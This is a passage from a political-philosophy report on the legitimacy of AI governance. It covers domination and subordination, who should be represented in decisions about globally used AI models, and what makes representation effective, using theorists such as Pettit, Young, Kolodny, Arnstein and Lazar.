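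Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, software used in the United States to help decide whether to detain people before trial. The head of Northpointe, the company that owns it, could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Suppose strict audits made wrongful detention very rare. Defendants would have more negative liberty, but one executive would still choose what fairness meant for all of them. If elected legislators chose the definition instead, and chose slightly worse, self-determination would improve but the risk of wrongful detention would rise.

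Republican theorists can answer the charge that their ideal is impossible, since the eyeball test does not require complete protection. Pettit also asks that everyone be equally secure, which already connects his view with Anderson's and Scheffler's.

Republican theorists argue for keeping non-domination as a single idea because unchecked power threatens all three of Lazar's values at once. A reformer who treats the values separately may reduce the risk of harm and report success while leaving the unchecked power in place. This is a good reason to keep using the idea of non-domination when looking for the source of a problem. Lazar's division is more useful for judging a proposed remedy, since audits, equal treatment and elections each help with some of the values more than others.

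Lazar also offers an answer to whether an AI company is a private party or a kind of government. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, which a social media company does when it polices speech. The state has to meet the strictest standards because it governs and because so much is at stake, so others who govern with comparably high stakes should meet similar standards. A company could therefore be an ordinary business when it sells a photo-editing tool and a governing power when it sets the rules of an assistant that millions of people rely on to deal with officials.

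### Four cases

The accounts agree more about an ignored consultation than about well-meaning founders, hidden sorting or officials who restrain themselves.

| Case | Domination in the republican sense | Domination in Young's sense | Subordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind founder has unchecked control | Yes, where basic liberties are at stake | Yes | Depends on how far the founder's power reaches |
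| An AI system sorts a person who never learns of it | Yes, if someone knowingly holds the power | Yes | No on Pettit's reading, but Kolodny's examples suggest otherwise |
| Officials restrain themselves voluntarily | Yes | Yes | No on Pettit's reading, but doubtful for high office |
| Officials consult a group politely and ignore it | Yes, unless the group has another check | Yes | Yes, if the power is great enough to require equal influence |

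Suppose a founder has the only real say in a company whose assistant millions of people use for work, and always makes sensible rules. Pettit would say the founder dominates those users as the kindly master does, though in a milder form. Young would also say the users are dominated, because they have no part in setting the rules.

On Kolodny's view, the founder, as a natural person, can be a superior. Kindness helps only if the founder acts for public reasons and uses no more discretion than those reasons require. That would be enough if the founder's power were like a professor's, but if it is closer to a senior minister's, users would also need equal influence over it. Kolodny does not say where company founders belong, and the answer probably depends on how easily people could manage without the product. Users who feel grateful to such a generous founder would be submitting, which on Pettit's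 reading is one of the things that create subordination.

In the second case, an employer's software might reject a job applicant before anybody reads the application, without the applicant ever hearing about the software. Pettit would still find domination, because the employer knows it can remove the option at will. But suppose the software has learned to mark down people with gaps in their employment, and neither the employer nor the developer has noticed. No one can use that effect at will, so it is hard to say who dominates the applicant through it. Young does not need to identify anyone who dominates the applicant, because she thinks oppression usually works through disadvantages that nobody intended, like the one suffered here by people who took time off to care for a parent.

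If people must be aware of subordination to suffer it, the applicant, who does not know about the software, has not been subordinated. This counts against requiring awareness, since an employer could then avoid the charge by keeping the software secret. Lazar has a better relational answer, which is that how people understand a relationship is part of what makes it equal. People who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals therefore do not have an equal relationship with them. On this view, secrecy makes the applicant's position worse.

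Civil servants like the Dutch ones might have legal power to use any data they wanted to find benefit fraud. They could decide, out of conscience, to use very little, to treat like cases alike and to give weight to what claimants think. Pettit would say that claimants are still at the officials' mercy, because the officials set these limits themselves and can lift them. Young's definition gives the same result, since it covers what others "can" determine without reciprocation, and she wants institutions that give people a part in decisions.

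Pettit suspects that Kolodny would be satisfied with officials' conscientious self-restraint, and quotes Kolodny's remark that equal influence "can rest on the disposition of people" who have greater power. But other parts of Kolodny's theory suggest otherwise. According to Wilson, Kolodny wants citizens to be able to choose the highest officials, overrule their decisions and give them directions. It is hard to see how citizens could have that ability if it depended on each official's conscience. For junior officials whose power stays below the higher threshold, self-restraint might be enough for Kolodny, and here he and Pettit do disagree.

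Suppose a city invites disabled residents to discuss software that will set their hours of home care. Staff listen and take notes, then buy the product they had already chosen. Pettit would say the meeting gave the residents no control, though they might have some elsewhere, for instance through a court that could overturn the choice. Young would say the residents had no part in determining conditions that will shape their daily lives. She also thinks respecting people involves being prepared to listen to them, and staff who had already made up their minds were not prepared to listen in that sense.

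Kolodny describes a similar arrangement on a larger scale. An autocrat could explain the reasons for and against every decision, allow a lively public discussion, and then do whatever the autocrat thought best. Despite all the deliberation, this would not be democracy, because nobody else would have any influence over the result. The residents can make this complaint against the city only if its power over their care passes Kolodny's higher threshold. If it does not, they might still object that the staff showed them too little regard by asking for their time and advice when nothing they said could have made a difference.

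## Who must be represented?

The city that ignored its disabled residents knew whom it should have included, but a developer whose AI model is used all over the world has no settled list of people to represent. Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a democratic decision the boundary problem. Voting cannot settle it, because people would first have to agree on who may vote, which raises the same question again. Song (2012) argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that democracy is more than a voting procedure because it also rests on values, above all the equality of its members, and that those values can help decide who belongs.

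The two best-known answers are the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone the decision governs.

### The all-affected principle

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but people abroad have no democratic way to influence him. Fung and Gray (2024) use the story in *The All-Affected Principle* to show the principle's appeal. If the project changes the climate for everyone, then everyone, wherever they live, should have a say in whether it goes ahead.

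In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that people vote with their neighbours because people who live close together have usually dealt with one another more often, more deeply, on more matters and with more certainty than people far apart. He thinks distance itself never mattered, so now that people can affect distant strangers in the same ways, those strangers have the same claim to a vote.

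Goodin had earlier argued that the principle must cover everyone a decision might affect, not only those it does affect. Song explains that Goodin considers the narrower version circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, and that depends on who decides. Goodin accepts that, under his broader version, virtually everyone in the world would have a vote on virtually everything.

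The usual objection is that this would include far too many people. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought nobody was likely to find a better general principle, but Fung and Gray recount that its implications made him uneasy. A friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in US elections. Song argues that for a democracy to hold together, its members need equal opportunities for influence, and enough concern for one another to compromise and to support those who are worse off. Song doubts that such ties could form across the whole world, or in an electorate whose membership changed with every decision.

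Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a claim to a say in it, either. Turning down a marriage proposal may affect the suitor deeply, but the suitor should have no vote on it. Hayward (2024), in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, reports that some critics therefore think decision-makers owe affected people consideration but not a share in the decision.

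*Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle* (Saunders-Hastings and Reich, 2024) describes a case of consideration without control. In 2000 the Gates Foundation began an HIV/AIDS programme in Botswana, and by 2005 AIDS deaths had fallen significantly. Pregnancy-related and child deaths rose over the same period, and some people suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from primary care. Critics also complained that the foundation had left the country's elected officials out of its decisions. The foundation meant well and probably saved many lives, but the people of Botswana had no secure way to make it weigh one kind of illness against another. An AI developer that studies its users' needs closely and then decides alone is in much the same position as the foundation.

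### The all-subjected principle

Abizadeh (2008) argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* that coercion subjects people to somebody else's will, even when it leaves them plenty of good options, so anyone who coerces others owes them a justification. On Abizadeh's account, liberals ask for a justification that everybody could accept in principle. An enlightened autocrat's laws might meet that standard, so democrats also require that the people being coerced have a real chance to take part, as free equals, in deciding how the state uses coercion.

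This principle looks much narrower than the all-affected principle, but Abizadeh argues that it still requires a state to give foreigners a part in deciding its border policy, because borders coerce them. Guards stop foreigners by force, and the law threatens those who try to cross anyway. He chooses the narrower principle to show that even it includes outsiders, not because he rejects the all-affected principle. Goodin adds that most states claim a right to punish foreigners abroad for certain acts, such as forging the state's currency.

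The all-subjected principle also faces the opposite objection, that it leaves out people with a serious complaint. Stephenson's billionaire gives no orders to anyone abroad, so a foreign farmer whose fields flood because of him is not under his rule. However much she loses, the principle gives her no right to representation.

It is also unclear whether a company can rule people, since it has no police. *Subjection and inclusion* (2023) reviews Ludvig Beckman's book on the boundary problem. Beckman ties subjection to "de facto authority", meaning authority that exists in practice. On a view like this, a company might count as ruling people who in practice have to live by its rules.

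### Effects that nobody decided on

Both principles start with a decision and identify the people it affects or binds. Hayward argues that the all-affected principle, in its usual form, therefore leaves out structural power, meaning the constraints that build up from laws, habits and physical surroundings without anyone choosing the result.

Hayward's example is the US Supreme Court case *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974). Lower courts had held that a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools could include the suburbs, and the proposed plan covered 53 suburban districts. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that federal courts could not impose a plan across district lines unless somebody showed that decisions in one district had caused segregation in another, or that officials had drawn the boundaries in order to segregate. The majority pointed out that the city's boundaries were more than a century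 old and neutral when drawn.

Hayward replies that the segregation had causes, but no single person or institution brought it about. From the 1930s, federal mortgage standards gave lower ratings to homes in racially mixed areas. White buyers who wanted a government-backed loan had to buy in white areas, and many moved to subsidised suburbs. Parents then looked for the best schools they could find. If we look for a single decision that segregated Detroit's schools, we will not find one, and we may conclude that nobody there was owed a say.

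An AI model can disadvantage people in a similar way. It may serve speakers of a minority language badly because little of its training text is in that language. The text is scarce because publishers, schools and governments neglected the language for generations, and the developer may never have discussed the shortage. Voting on the developer's proposals would not help these speakers much if none of the proposals mentioned them.

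Hayward would therefore give people an adequate and equal capacity to shape the power relations that limit what they can do. This includes votes, help with bringing court cases, and protection for strikes and protests. Hayward admits that the broader principle is harder to put into practice. It also conflicts with Pettit's view that only agents can dominate. A republican who agrees with Pettit can still accept much of Hayward's advice, since people who can organise and set agendas can better check the agents who hold power over them.

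### One model used worldwide

A company in one country may build a model that people use in a hundred others. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), argues that the people with a claim on such a company include the communities that host its data centres, workers along its data supply chain, users, and populations exposed to wider risks. AI often affects these people without their knowledge or consent. The list should also include people whom the system judges even though they never use it.

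| Group | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle | What they have most at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Included | Included if the company's rules count as ruling them | The model's rules, access and price |
| People the model judges who never use it | Included | Ruled by the employer or office that decides, and perhaps by the developer | Where deployers use the model and how it assesses people |
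| Workers who prepare its data | Included | Ruled by their employer and their own state | Pay, safety and workload |
| Neighbours of its data centres | Included | Ruled by local and national authorities | Water, energy costs and the choice of site |
| Citizens of states with no say over the developer | Included if the model affects them | Included if the developer's home state enforces its laws against them, or if the company rules them | Access, and whether to build the model at all |

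The all-affected principle includes nearly everybody and provides little basis for distinguishing their claims. Under the all-subjected principle, a person's claim is often against somebody other than the developer. A rejected job applicant, for example, would have to take the matter up with the employer, even if the employer cannot see how the model reached its score and could not change it. If a hundred employers rely on the same model, the applicant would have to persuade each of them separately to challenge a rule that one company wrote.

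A group's claim to influence should depend on the decision being made. People who live beside a data centre have a strong claim to influence how much water it takes, but living there gives them no special claim over what the model tells tenants about the law. Fung and Gray note that influence can take many forms, including a vote, a right to speak, a union, or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects of their decisions. They also describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire. Used this way, it identifies decisions that harm people who have no influence over them, but leaves the remedy open.

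That modest use fits the republican and relational arguments best. Gray himself holds that influence should follow power, so that people can protect themselves from domination and from having others displace their judgment. A rival company that loses customers to the model is affected by it, but that loss alone does not put the company at the developer's mercy. A benefit claimant whose income depends on the model's score may well be at the developer's mercy. The people with the strongest claim to representation are therefore those whose choices or conditions of life an AI system shapes, whether or not they use it. The rest of this report calls them the affected people, and their claim is stronger the more unchecked the power over them is.

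### Rules without a political community

A parliament makes laws in the name of a particular people, who can recognise the laws as theirs even when they dislike them. By contrast, Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that the rules an AI company writes for its model lack a credible link to any identifiable political community.

Abiri separates legitimacy from alignment, the technical work of making AI systems safe and giving them the right objectives. Even a perfectly benevolent system could face a crisis of legitimacy if the public did not accept anyone's right to set its objectives. Social media companies have tried to earn acceptance by copying public institutions. They wrote rules in legal language and offered appeals, and Meta set up an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions, much as a court does. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary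 and may justify how a company moderates speech, but cannot justify its power to do so. Abiri would therefore bring AI rules into public institutions that people already recognise.

Legitimacy in Abiri's sense depends on what people believe, which limits what the argument can show. Users might come to accept a company's authority because its products are good, just as a slave might accept a kindly master. Republicans would still object to the company's power. But the missing community is a problem for them too, because popular control needs a people to exercise it. The Gradient's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Demos* asks whether Swedes should have a say in decisions made in the United States that affect their lives, and finds no body of people on whose behalf they could claim it. There is no world citizenship, and the users of Google's products do not think of themselves as a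 group.

It may be a mistake to wait for such a group to form. Hayward observes that Americans feel little attachment to their school districts, yet they elect school boards. People can evidently govern one narrow matter together without sharing much of an identity. But each school district was created by a state that can redraw it, while no comparable authority can define the worldwide users of an AI model as a group.

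### Representation across borders

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object to the habit of judging AI governance only by whether it prevents bad outcomes and promotes good ones, because this overlooks how people make the decisions. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they grant that technology companies may improve transparency and accountability, but deny that these companies currently have the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic.

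Erman and Furendal (2026) warn in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* that control of AI by powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies. They want affected people to have structures for influencing regulation, and they think these structures need robust legal frameworks.

States would presumably have to agree on such laws, so it matters which states take part and whom they represent. In April 2026, before the first meeting of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, IHRB wrote that the people most exposed to harm were underrepresented in international efforts. Giving every government a seat would help but would not be enough, because a minister from a dictatorship may bargain hard with a foreign developer and still not represent the dissidents whom the ministry tracks with that developer's model.

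Song would keep the electorate within the state, partly because states protect equal rights and give voters clear links to their representatives. A state can still hear from outsiders. Song discusses the philosopher David Miller's proposal that people whom a foreign government might coerce could send representatives to address its legislature before it decides. Song replies that if coercion gives these people their claim, a hearing is less than they are owed. Still, for an AI developer's home state, holding hearings would be better than not hearing from outsiders at all, and it would not require a world electorate.

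Goodin proposes a higher tier of government in which outsiders would vote, with authority only over matters that lower tiers cannot or will not handle well. Everyone would have one vote for a representative, which Goodin thinks is fair when a body deals with many different matters, because someone with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. A school board or water board deals with too few matters for this to work. It might have to give more votes to people with more at stake, but people asked how much they had at stake would have reason to exaggerate.

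A world assembly that governed only AI would be a single-purpose body, more like a water board than a parliament. A casual user who asks for recipes and a refugee whose asylum claim is assessed by an AI model would have an equal vote, and there are many more casual users. The assembly would need either a much wider remit or some other way to protect people with a great deal at stake.

### Should disadvantaged groups have their own representatives?

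In *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, Young argues that a democracy should provide specific representation for oppressed groups, meaning those that social institutions keep from developing and using their abilities. Privileged groups do not need it, because others already listen to them and tend to treat their outlook as neutral. When everyone takes part only as an individual, that outlook usually determines what counts as a problem or a reasonable answer. Oppressed groups also know things that others do not, such as how a rule affects someone who cannot use stairs or does not speak the official language.

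Young wants public money to help these groups organise and work out what they think. She also wants them to be able to propose policies, and officials to have to show that they have considered the proposals. She would give a group a veto over policies that affect it directly, such as those on women's reproductive rights or the use of land on Native American reservations. By the same reasoning, disabled people might be able to block software that sets their hours of home care.

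The main objection to group representation is that it can treat a group as having one fixed view. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, raise this problem for AI systems that depict groups rather than act on their behalf. Researchers survey members of a group, for instance, and treat the results as the truth about how a model should portray it. Some have a model play a member of a culture and rate how well other answers represent that culture. But people dispute who belongs to a group, its identity changes over time, and its members disagree, so it is unclear who has the authority to say what misrepresents them.

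The same difficulties arise when someone speaks for a group on a committee. If a developer appoints one person to represent Muslims, people in every later meeting may treat that person's opinions as the Muslim position, and Muslims who disagree will find it harder to be heard than before. Engelmann and Susser add that even an accurate portrayal of a group can help keep it in a low position. They would ask whether AI systems let people take part in society as equals, a standard they draw from the philosopher Nancy Fraser.

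In her later work on democracy, Young offers a partial answer by distinguishing a group's perspective from its interests and opinions. People in similar social positions tend to notice similar things and ask similar questions, but they may reach opposite conclusions. Two wheelchair users might both ask how home-care software handles a day when the lift is broken, yet disagree about whether the city should buy the software. Several representatives with different opinions could bring that shared experience into a decision without pretending that the group agrees.

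This answer works better for some of Young's proposals than for others. A group can show its disagreements by putting forward three rival policies, but when it decides whether to veto a policy it has to say yes or no, and somebody has to decide who speaks for the group.

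## What makes representation effective?

Finding the right people to speak for a group does not ensure that anybody acts on what they say. Suppose a developer sells software that cities use to set disabled people's hours of home care, and creates a nine-member board to approve the software's rules by majority vote. Four members receive home care themselves, and the other five are managers at the company. If the managers agree among themselves, they can outvote the other four on every rule, even though the developer can truthfully announce that people who depend on its software hold nearly half the seats.

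Representation is effective when the views of affected people carry due weight and can change decisions. A seat, vote or consultation that gives people no real influence is only nominal representation.

### What a representative is supposed to do

Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* is still the usual starting point for political theorists. She says that representing people means making them present again where they are absent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she thought this could mean that a representative is authorised by the people represented, is accountable to them, resembles them, or acts for them. Pitkin also discusses symbolic representation, which depends on whether people accept somebody as standing for them.

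Authorisation concerns how representatives get their position. The developer could let care recipients elect their four board members, but only from a shortlist written by its managers. Even a fair election would show only that the four hold their seats legitimately, not that they do anything useful there.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability. Representatives may have to explain what they have done, or people may be able to punish them for it, usually by voting them out. Either can be ineffective without the other. Care recipients might receive a thorough report from a board member every month but have no way to replace a member whose reports appal them. Or they might have the right to vote members out but no way to find out how each member voted.

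Mansbridge thinks that threats of punishment often fail, and that people do better to choose representatives who already share their aims and then question them regularly. This is sensible advice for care recipients choosing their own four members. Relying on it for the managers would be risky, because their aims may conflict with the recipients' whenever a more generous rule would make the software harder to sell.

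A company can easily fake representation based on resemblance, for example by choosing a wheelchair user who agrees with it. Resemblance may also conflict with accountability. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that people may more readily accept representatives they elected, while a lottery may produce representatives who are more like them. They do not say which is better, and regard this trade-off as a difficulty for every system of representation.

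Acting for people means advancing their interests, but theorists disagree about whether to judge those interests by what people say they want or by a more objective standard. The objective standard is easy to abuse because the manager of a care service, for example, could reject everything its recipients ask for and claim to be serving their best interests.

A representative could satisfy all of these conditions and still achieve nothing. For example, care recipients could freely elect a board member who reports back to them, shares their experience and argues well for what they need, but who loses every vote by five to four. Pitkin's senses of representation mainly describe a representative's relationship with the people represented, but effective representation also depends on the representative's relationship with the people who make the decision.

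### From domination to due weight

Wielinga and Buijsman reach a similar conclusion from Young's account of domination as one-way control over the conditions in which people act. A search engine or social media feed shapes what millions of people read, and many would struggle without it. To avoid domination by the developers and deployers of such systems, people need some control over them in return.

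Wielinga and Buijsman require that a decision-making process represent the people an AI system affects, above all the oppressed groups that would otherwise lack control over it. But representation gives these groups no control if the people with power can ignore their representatives. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore also require decision-makers to give the groups' views due weight and consider them on their merits.

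Wielinga and Buijsman find support for both requirements in research on how people judge procedures. People tend to accept even unfavourable results more readily when they have had a chance to speak ("voice") and when those in charge seem willing to consider their needs ("benevolence"). In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. The algorithm seemed fairer to members when they could try other divisions, discuss the alternatives and overrule it, but not when its rules were explained, although 80% of the groups kept its division unchanged. Members may have valued having the power to change the result, or may simply have satisfied themselves that no better division existed, and Wielinga and Buijsman accept that the experiment fits both explanations.

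Evidence of this kind shows what people experience as fair, and a skilful company could produce that experience without giving up any power. Requiring benevolence is also awkward for a republican, because managers who listen with real sympathy and then do as they think best are in much the same position as the kindly master. Wielinga and Buijsman say that people's actual inclusion matters, not their effect on the outcome. Republicans would answer that inclusion protects nobody unless people can still change a decision after the managers stop being sympathetic. Effective representation therefore needs both due weight and the power to change decisions.

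Wielinga and Buijsman do not say how to measure the weight a group's views are due. Due weight cannot mean that a group always gets its way, since affected people disagree with one another and are sometimes wrong. The weight, like the claim to be represented at all, can reasonably depend on the decision. The care recipients' views should count heavily in deciding on a rule that cuts their hours, and much less in deciding where the company rents its offices.

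### Why an equal vote is not enough

Under Kolodny's test, two people have equal influence over a decision if their votes have the same chance of being decisive, assuming every pattern of other people's votes is equally likely. A vote is decisive if changing it would change the result.

On the nine-member board, a proposal passes if at least five members support it. One member's vote is therefore decisive when the other eight split four to four. Those eight can vote yes or no in 2⁸ = 256 patterns, and 70 of these are even splits. Each member is decisive in about 27% of the patterns, so all nine have equal influence.

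Now suppose the five managers always vote together. They have a majority, so no care recipient's vote is ever decisive. The formula still gives all nine members equal influence, each with a 27% chance of casting the deciding vote, because it assumes that every voting pattern is equally likely, however the members really vote.

The formula makes more sense given Kolodny's concern with subordination. A person with an equal vote cannot complain that any other individual had more say. But the care recipients' complaint is about five people together. As Pettit notes, Kolodny concedes that the assumption behind the formula is "utterly artificial and unrealistic" and that a persistent minority with little real influence could satisfy it. Voters in a heavily gerrymandered country could also satisfy it.

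Election results confirm that the assumption is unrealistic. If every pattern of votes were equally likely, a hundredfold increase in the size of an electorate would make each vote about ten times less likely to be decisive. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, found that in US and European elections a vote becomes roughly a hundred times less likely to be decisive. The formula could still fairly be defended as a measure of only the power that the voting rule itself gives each person, rather than as a forecast. But someone who wants to know whether care recipients have any influence over the board then needs to look beyond the voting rule.

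Calculating each person's chance of being decisive from how people actually vote would not solve the problem, as Ingham and Kolodny (2023) show in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* They imagine 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who regularly vote on whether to keep white supremacy. All the white voters vote yes and all the black voters vote no. No voter of either race is decisive, because the result would be the same if any one person switched sides. The inequality appears only between the groups, because white voters as a group always decide the result and black voters as a group never do.

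The margin on the developer's board is narrower. A manager who voted against the other managers could change the result, but only if all four care recipients did the same. If the managers had six seats and care recipients had three, no member of either group could change a result alone. By this measure, members of both groups would again have equal individual power, namely none, although the managers would win every vote.

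Arash Abizadeh thinks that each member of a permanent majority has more power because they can count on others to vote the same way. Ingham and Kolodny object that this confuses power with getting the outcome one wants. Their example is a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but it would have come without them. Similarly, a white voter in a permanent white majority can expect to win without being able to affect the result.

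This dispute is about how to measure one person's power, and the black voters have a serious complaint whichever side is right. They can object that the policy oppresses them or that their group has no power over it, and either objection is reason enough to change the institution. The care recipients on the board would also fail Pettit's tough-luck test, since they have good reason to think that losing every vote is more than bad luck. They could not trade votes with the managers, because the managers already win on every issue.

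### Arnstein's ladder

Equal votes can leave people powerless. In *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Arnstein tried to work out what would give them power by sorting real programmes according to how much power they gave citizens. She had been the chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme to improve poor urban neighbourhoods.

Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win people's support or to correct their supposed failings. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she calls degrees of tokenism. People hear about plans, give opinions or even sit on committees, but others keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain real power at the sixth rung, partnership, where they negotiate with officials and neither side can change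 the ground rules alone. Delegated power gives citizens the dominant say over a particular programme, and citizen control, the top rung, lets them run it.

Arnstein's cases show that people can have seats and votes but no power. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the plan put four in the white district and two in the black one. When black representatives objected, a city official gave a long technical answer about land and costs. Most residents did not understand it, but the residents endorsed the plan. Federal observers saw that the city could have afforded a fairer one.

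Repeated surveys found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds more than anything else, but most of the mothers had answered without knowing what they could ask for. Arnstein suspects that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. An AI developer could make the same mistake by asking users which of three tones of voice they prefer in an assistant, when many of them would rather discuss what it does with their medical questions.

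In Philadelphia, residents had only five of the eleven seats on the committee that planned their neighbourhood's programme, but no plan could go to the city council until officials had settled any differences with the residents' organisation. The organisation could also propose its own plans. It received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for organisers, planners and other experts, and gave residents who led the work $7 a meeting. The residents did not have full control, because the council could still veto the final plan. They had won these terms by threatening to protest against the city's application for federal money.

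Arnstein admits that the ladder is a simplification. The poor don't all want the same things, nor do the powerful, and a more accurate ladder might need 150 rungs. She also lists objections to citizen control, including that it can divide public services into small, costly units and let self-serving local leaders take over. Another objection is that residents may gain control of a programme without enough money to run it.

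Republicans have another reason not to treat the top rung as the goal, which is that the ladder measures how much power citizens have gained but not whether anyone can check how they use it. If one association of disabled people took complete control of the home-care software, a care recipient whom its leaders disliked would still be subject to someone else's unchecked power.

### When inclusion exploits people

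Participation also takes work, and the people with the most at stake often have the least time for it. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus argues that institutions can wrong marginalised people by including them as well as by excluding them. Wielinga and Buijsman use her account to identify four ways this could happen when organisations consult people about AI.

The knowledge people contribute may mainly benefit those who already have power. For example, care recipients might tell managers which rules will cause complaints, which helps the company sell more software without getting anyone more care. An institution may also let people speak but then disregard them based on its own standards of competence or trustworthiness, for instance by dismissing everything that comes without statistics.

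An institution that has long shut a group out may expect its members to make up for everything the institution failed to learn. Pohlhaus compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. Finally, the procedure may have no way to recognise the experience that people are asked to describe. For example, people of colour who describe small everyday slights may have to prove that each one was not a misunderstanding, which is nearly impossible.

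A later article, *Group Agential Epistemic Injustice*, extends this concern to organised groups. An institution can include such a group but treat its criticism in a way that leaves the group less able to resist. For example, a developer might put a disability group's logo in its brochure and describe the group's objections as valuable feedback.

Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, recording what they say so that anyone can check what came of it, and letting them choose which issues to discuss. They would also involve people more in governing AI systems than in designing them, because governing gives people control, while design work is more likely to serve the company. They think it is unfair to ask people for their time if their views cannot affect the decision.

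Paying participants helps, but it isn't enough. Wielinga and Buijsman say that paid participation would be no more exploitative than other paid work, but this offers little reassurance because some companies mistreat the workers who label their data. A board member who needs the developer's fee also has a reason not to displease the developer. Paying board members from a fund that the developer cannot cut off reduces this pressure. It can also be hard for people to refuse an invitation to participate, especially if it comes from the office that decides their benefits.

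### The duty to explain

The Providence residents show that people can have elected representatives and still not understand what they are agreeing to. Lazar argues that democracy, as well as good manners, requires people who govern others to explain themselves to them. When the stakes are high, he thinks, governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can tell that its holders have the right to use it and are using it properly. He calls this the publicity requirement.

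Lazar compares authorising a government to giving consent. Consent means little if you do not know what you are consenting to, and you cannot sensibly withdraw it if you cannot find out what has happened since. In his example, a town uses a computer to pick a hundred litter wardens at random. The computer notifies only the people it picks, and the town keeps no record. A stranger then orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. The stranger may be a genuine warden, but neither you nor anybody nearby can find out. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its wardens authority.

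On this view, the powerful owe the duty first to the whole political community, because everyone has an interest in who governs and how. They must be able to explain any decision when asked, but they do not have to explain each one as they make it. People mainly need to know what rules an AI system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and which humans are responsible. The powerful do not have to explain every calculation inside the model.

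Australia's "Robodebt" system shows why people need to know the rules that automated systems apply to them. It automatically sent thousands of people notices demanding that they repay benefits, and its errors did the most harm to those who could least afford them. A lawsuit revealed that the system relied on averaging people's income, which Lazar says it should not have done. Claimants could have objected to that rule without reading any computer code, but only if they had known about it.

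A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual, because researchers can test treatments in controlled trials and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors and believe the doctors want them to recover. A court that detains someone because software predicts another arrest can never find out what that person would have done if released. The number of hours of home care someone needs also depends partly on what sort of life they should be able to lead, which no trial can settle.

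Lazar's argument needs some adjustment for an AI model used in a hundred countries, because the people its developer governs belong to many political communities. The natural extension is that the developer owes explanations to everyone affected, wherever they live, in languages they can read. Explanation is necessary for effective representation but not sufficient, because a developer could explain a rule perfectly and still ignore everyone who objected to it.

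### Six questions

The arguments and cases so far suggest six questions to ask about any arrangement that is said to represent people. No single theory contains all six, and the list is this reference's own synthesis.

| Question | Main support | How an organisation could comply in name only |
|---|---|---|
| **Information:** Can affected people learn what is decided, and why? | Lazar's duty of explanation; Kolodny's view that equal influence must be informed | Publish the rules in terms that only specialists understand |
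| **Agenda:** Can they help set the agenda? | Young's view that oppressed groups should propose policies; Arnstein's case of the mothers' surveys | Invite comments only on its own proposals |
| **Weight:** Must decision-makers answer their views, and can those views change the result? | Wielinga and Buijsman's due weight; Pettit's popular control | Reply politely to every comment and change nothing |
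| **Removal:** Can they remove the decision-makers? | Pettit on choosing officials; Lazar on replacing those who fail | Let people vote out their own spokesperson but not the managers |
| **Contestation:** Can a person or group challenge a decision before a body that can change it? | Pettit and Lazar | Send appeals to the managers who made the decision |
| **Resources:** Do they have the time, money and advice to take part? | Pohlhaus on exploitation; Arnstein's Philadelphia case | Offer a seat at unpaid meetings during working hours |

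*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) also draws on the participation ladder and arrives at a similar list for AI systems that shape public space. The list includes rights to notice, to documents people can understand, to participation that carries power, and to contest decisions and obtain a remedy. It adds a right against extractive uses of people's data and a right to have differing views represented. It has no separate right to remove decision-makers, although Mushkani proposes that cities regularly reconsider whether to keep a system.

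Removal is the most disputed of the six. Someone who cares only about good results might welcome information and contestation, which help to catch mistakes, but see no reason to let the public dismiss competent managers. The removal question is whether care recipients share control over somebody who can replace the people in charge, as citizens do when the legislators they elect can dismiss the head of a public agency. This does not require care recipients to elect the company's engineers, and even Pettit does not want voters to choose every official.

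It is hardest to establish whether people's views can change a result, because people may get what they want without having any influence. If the managers on a board adopt only the suggestions they already planned to adopt, care recipients may appear to have a long record of success. Better evidence would be a case in which the managers preferred one rule but had to accept another, or had to drop a proposal because they could not answer an objection.

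The answers do not simply add up to a score, because some safeguards depend on others. A right of appeal is useless to people who never learn about the decision, and a right to dismiss managers is of little use to people who have no time to organise. But strength in one respect can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, a court may still give real protection to a permanent minority that loses every vote. The standard should also be higher when more power is at stake.

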